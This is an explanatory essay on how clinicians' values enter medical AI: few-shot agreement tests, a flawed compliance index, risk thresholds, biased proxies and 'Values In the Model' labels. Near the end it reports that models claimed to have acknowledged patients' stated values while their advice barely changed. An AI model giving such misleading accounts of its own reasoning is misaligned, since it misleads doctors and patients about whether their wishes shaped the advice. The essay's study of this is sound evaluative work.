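Clinicians can put their values into a language model most directly by writing instructions or giving examples. Kohane, a physician, tested this with 200 pairs of patients competing for one appointment. Kohane chose one patient from each pair, then compared those choices with the models' choices before and after the models saw 100 of Kohane's decisions on other pairs. The table gives the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

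| | Agreement before | Agreement after | Compliance index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| **Gemini Advanced** | 0.23 | 0.14 | −0.34 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.37 |

The examples seem to have raised one model's agreement with Kohane and lowered that of two others. But Kohane ran each test only three times, and the results varied so much between runs that these changes could be due to chance. Kohane also might not have made the same 200 decisions again a month later, so we don't know how high the agreement could have been.

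The last column is Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index (ACI), which combines two changes:

ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before)

The score adds the change in a model's agreement with the clinician to the weighted change in its consistency across runs. Kohane set the weight on consistency to 1, so both changes count equally. For GPT-4o, agreement rose by 0.09 and consistency by 0.33, for a score of 0.42.

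The index can be misleading because it rewards consistency even when the model agrees less with the clinician. When Kohane told GPT-4o to favour whichever patient would gain more quality-adjusted years of life, the model's agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09. But its three runs became identical, so it scored 1.07, the highest in the study. The model may still have followed the instruction well, since Kohane's own decisions didn't follow that rule. A hospital should therefore look at the two parts of the index separately.

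Kohane also tested a change of policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranked 20 pairs from groups of clearly different severity exactly as Kohane did. When Kohane changed the standard to put anyone with eye pain first, Claude's agreement dropped to 0.31 and stayed there after it saw 81 examples. Kohane did not try stating the rule in words, which would be more sensible for a hospital. The models are two years old, so the study is more useful for its method than as a guide to current systems.

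### Predictors, thresholds and ratings

Clinicians can also influence a system's values by choosing what it measures. If a program uses past spending to estimate medical need, it will underestimate the needs of people who couldn't get care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a case where a cost-based proxy built existing inequities into an algorithm's predictions. Clinicians who revise a score's questions, as they did with the head injury score, have a chance to remove such a measure. Developers can also train for fairness directly. In the dermatology study by Xuhai Xu and colleagues, a classifier trained to work about equally well on light and dark skin narrowed the gap between the public's accuracy on light skin and on dark skin.

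A threshold for acting on a risk estimate is a value judgement that clinicians can express as a number. Let M be the harm of missing a disease and F the harm of a false alarm. If the patient's risk is p, the expected harm of doing nothing is p × M, and the expected harm of acting is (1 − p) × F. Acting is better when the first is larger, which happens above this threshold:

Threshold = F ÷ (F + M)

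When Xu and colleagues scored how dangerous changed answers were in their audit, they gave a missed serious condition a weight of 1.0 and a false alarm a weight of 0.3. A hospital that used the same weights to decide whom to scan would scan patients whose risk was above 23% (0.3 ÷ 1.3). The girl with the headache, whose head injury score gave her a 10% risk, would not get a CT scan there, but she would at a hospital that scans every child above 5%. The second hospital is implicitly treating a missed brain injury as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary scan.

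Which of two scores is better depends on the same judgement. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children with head injuries have a brain injury. At the rates Feng and colleagues reported, the PECARN rule would miss three of the 50 and the new score four or five. But using PECARN would lead to scans for about 418 uninjured children, compared with about 180 for the new score. Each extra injury caught with PECARN would mean roughly 160 more unnecessary scans. Parents and doctors could reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it, but they would know what the trade-off was.

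Ratings used in training are much harder to inspect because, even if clinicians do the rating, nobody can read the resulting priorities directly from the model. Training may also turn a narrow majority view into a fixed rule. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* reports that when clinicians considered a conflict between autonomy and imminent harm, 53% put preventing harm first and 47% autonomy. A model trained to give the more popular answer could recommend intervention in almost every such case.

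### Whose values a system should follow

That split is one reason to doubt that clinicians' input makes a system more ethical. Another is that clinicians have biases, which a model could learn from their decisions and ratings. Their decisions also don't always reflect what patients want. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do. If a hospital tuned a model to its own doctors' decisions, the doctors' habits might become harder to change.

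But leaving clinicians out wouldn't make a system neutral. AMIA's *How To Put The Missing Human Values Back Into AI*, a summary of a conference panel, points out that human values enter every model at each stage of development, and that they may come from patients, clinicians or third parties. An insurer, for example, might prefer a higher threshold for scans. A clinician who can see and change the threshold gives the patient some protection, even if her own judgement is imperfect.

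One response to disagreement is to collect many more opinions. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes recording both what clinicians decide and what they think they should decide, in many different settings. Kohane also thinks developers should adjust models to local values, according to Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?*. This makes sense where communities reasonably differ about, say, how long to continue treatment near the end of life, but it would be a mistake where the local custom is to give poorer patients fewer tests. Recording ideal as well as actual decisions could help distinguish these cases, though clinicians may not recognise their own biases.

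A hospital could also show doctors recommendations from several models with different priorities. Chandak and colleagues found that values did not vary significantly more or less among the 12 models than among the 25 physicians. But someone would have to choose the models and decide what to do when their recommendations differ, and both choices involve values.

Publishing a system's value choices would let people outside the hospital object to them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Sanjay Basu (2026) tested how to fill in a proposed "Values In the Model" label, modeled on food nutrition labels. When the patient had expressed no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its own recommendations 3.5 on a scale from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive), while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro rated theirs 2. GPT-5.2 scored 4 on a heart case and 3 on a cancer case, so a single number for each model might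 mislead. The test demonstrates the method but doesn't provide usable data for a label, because it covered only two cases and had no outside check on the models' ratings.

A label describes a system's defaults, but an individual patient may want something else. Basu added statements of patients' wishes to the two cases, for example that quality of life mattered more than its length. Every response from the four models included a statement that the model had acknowledged the patient's values. Yet the models' ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the five-point scale, and not always in the expected direction. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings moved in the expected direction in five of every eight tests. A small change is not necessarily wrong, since a patient with chest pain may need the same tests whatever she values. But when the change is small, the model's statement is weak evidence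 that her values affected the advice.

Basu also used the heart case to test six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better to the patient's values. The two most successful raised the number of ratings that moved in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, which could easily be chance. The model responded slightly less to the patient's values when it had to list them before reasoning.

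A doctor can test the system by entering her patient's case again with the opposite preference. If it recommends the same operation whether the patient wants to live as long as possible or to stay out of hospital, the preference probably had little effect. The operation might still be the best option in both cases, so the doctor would need to ask the patient, who can weigh its risks and benefits against their own wishes.
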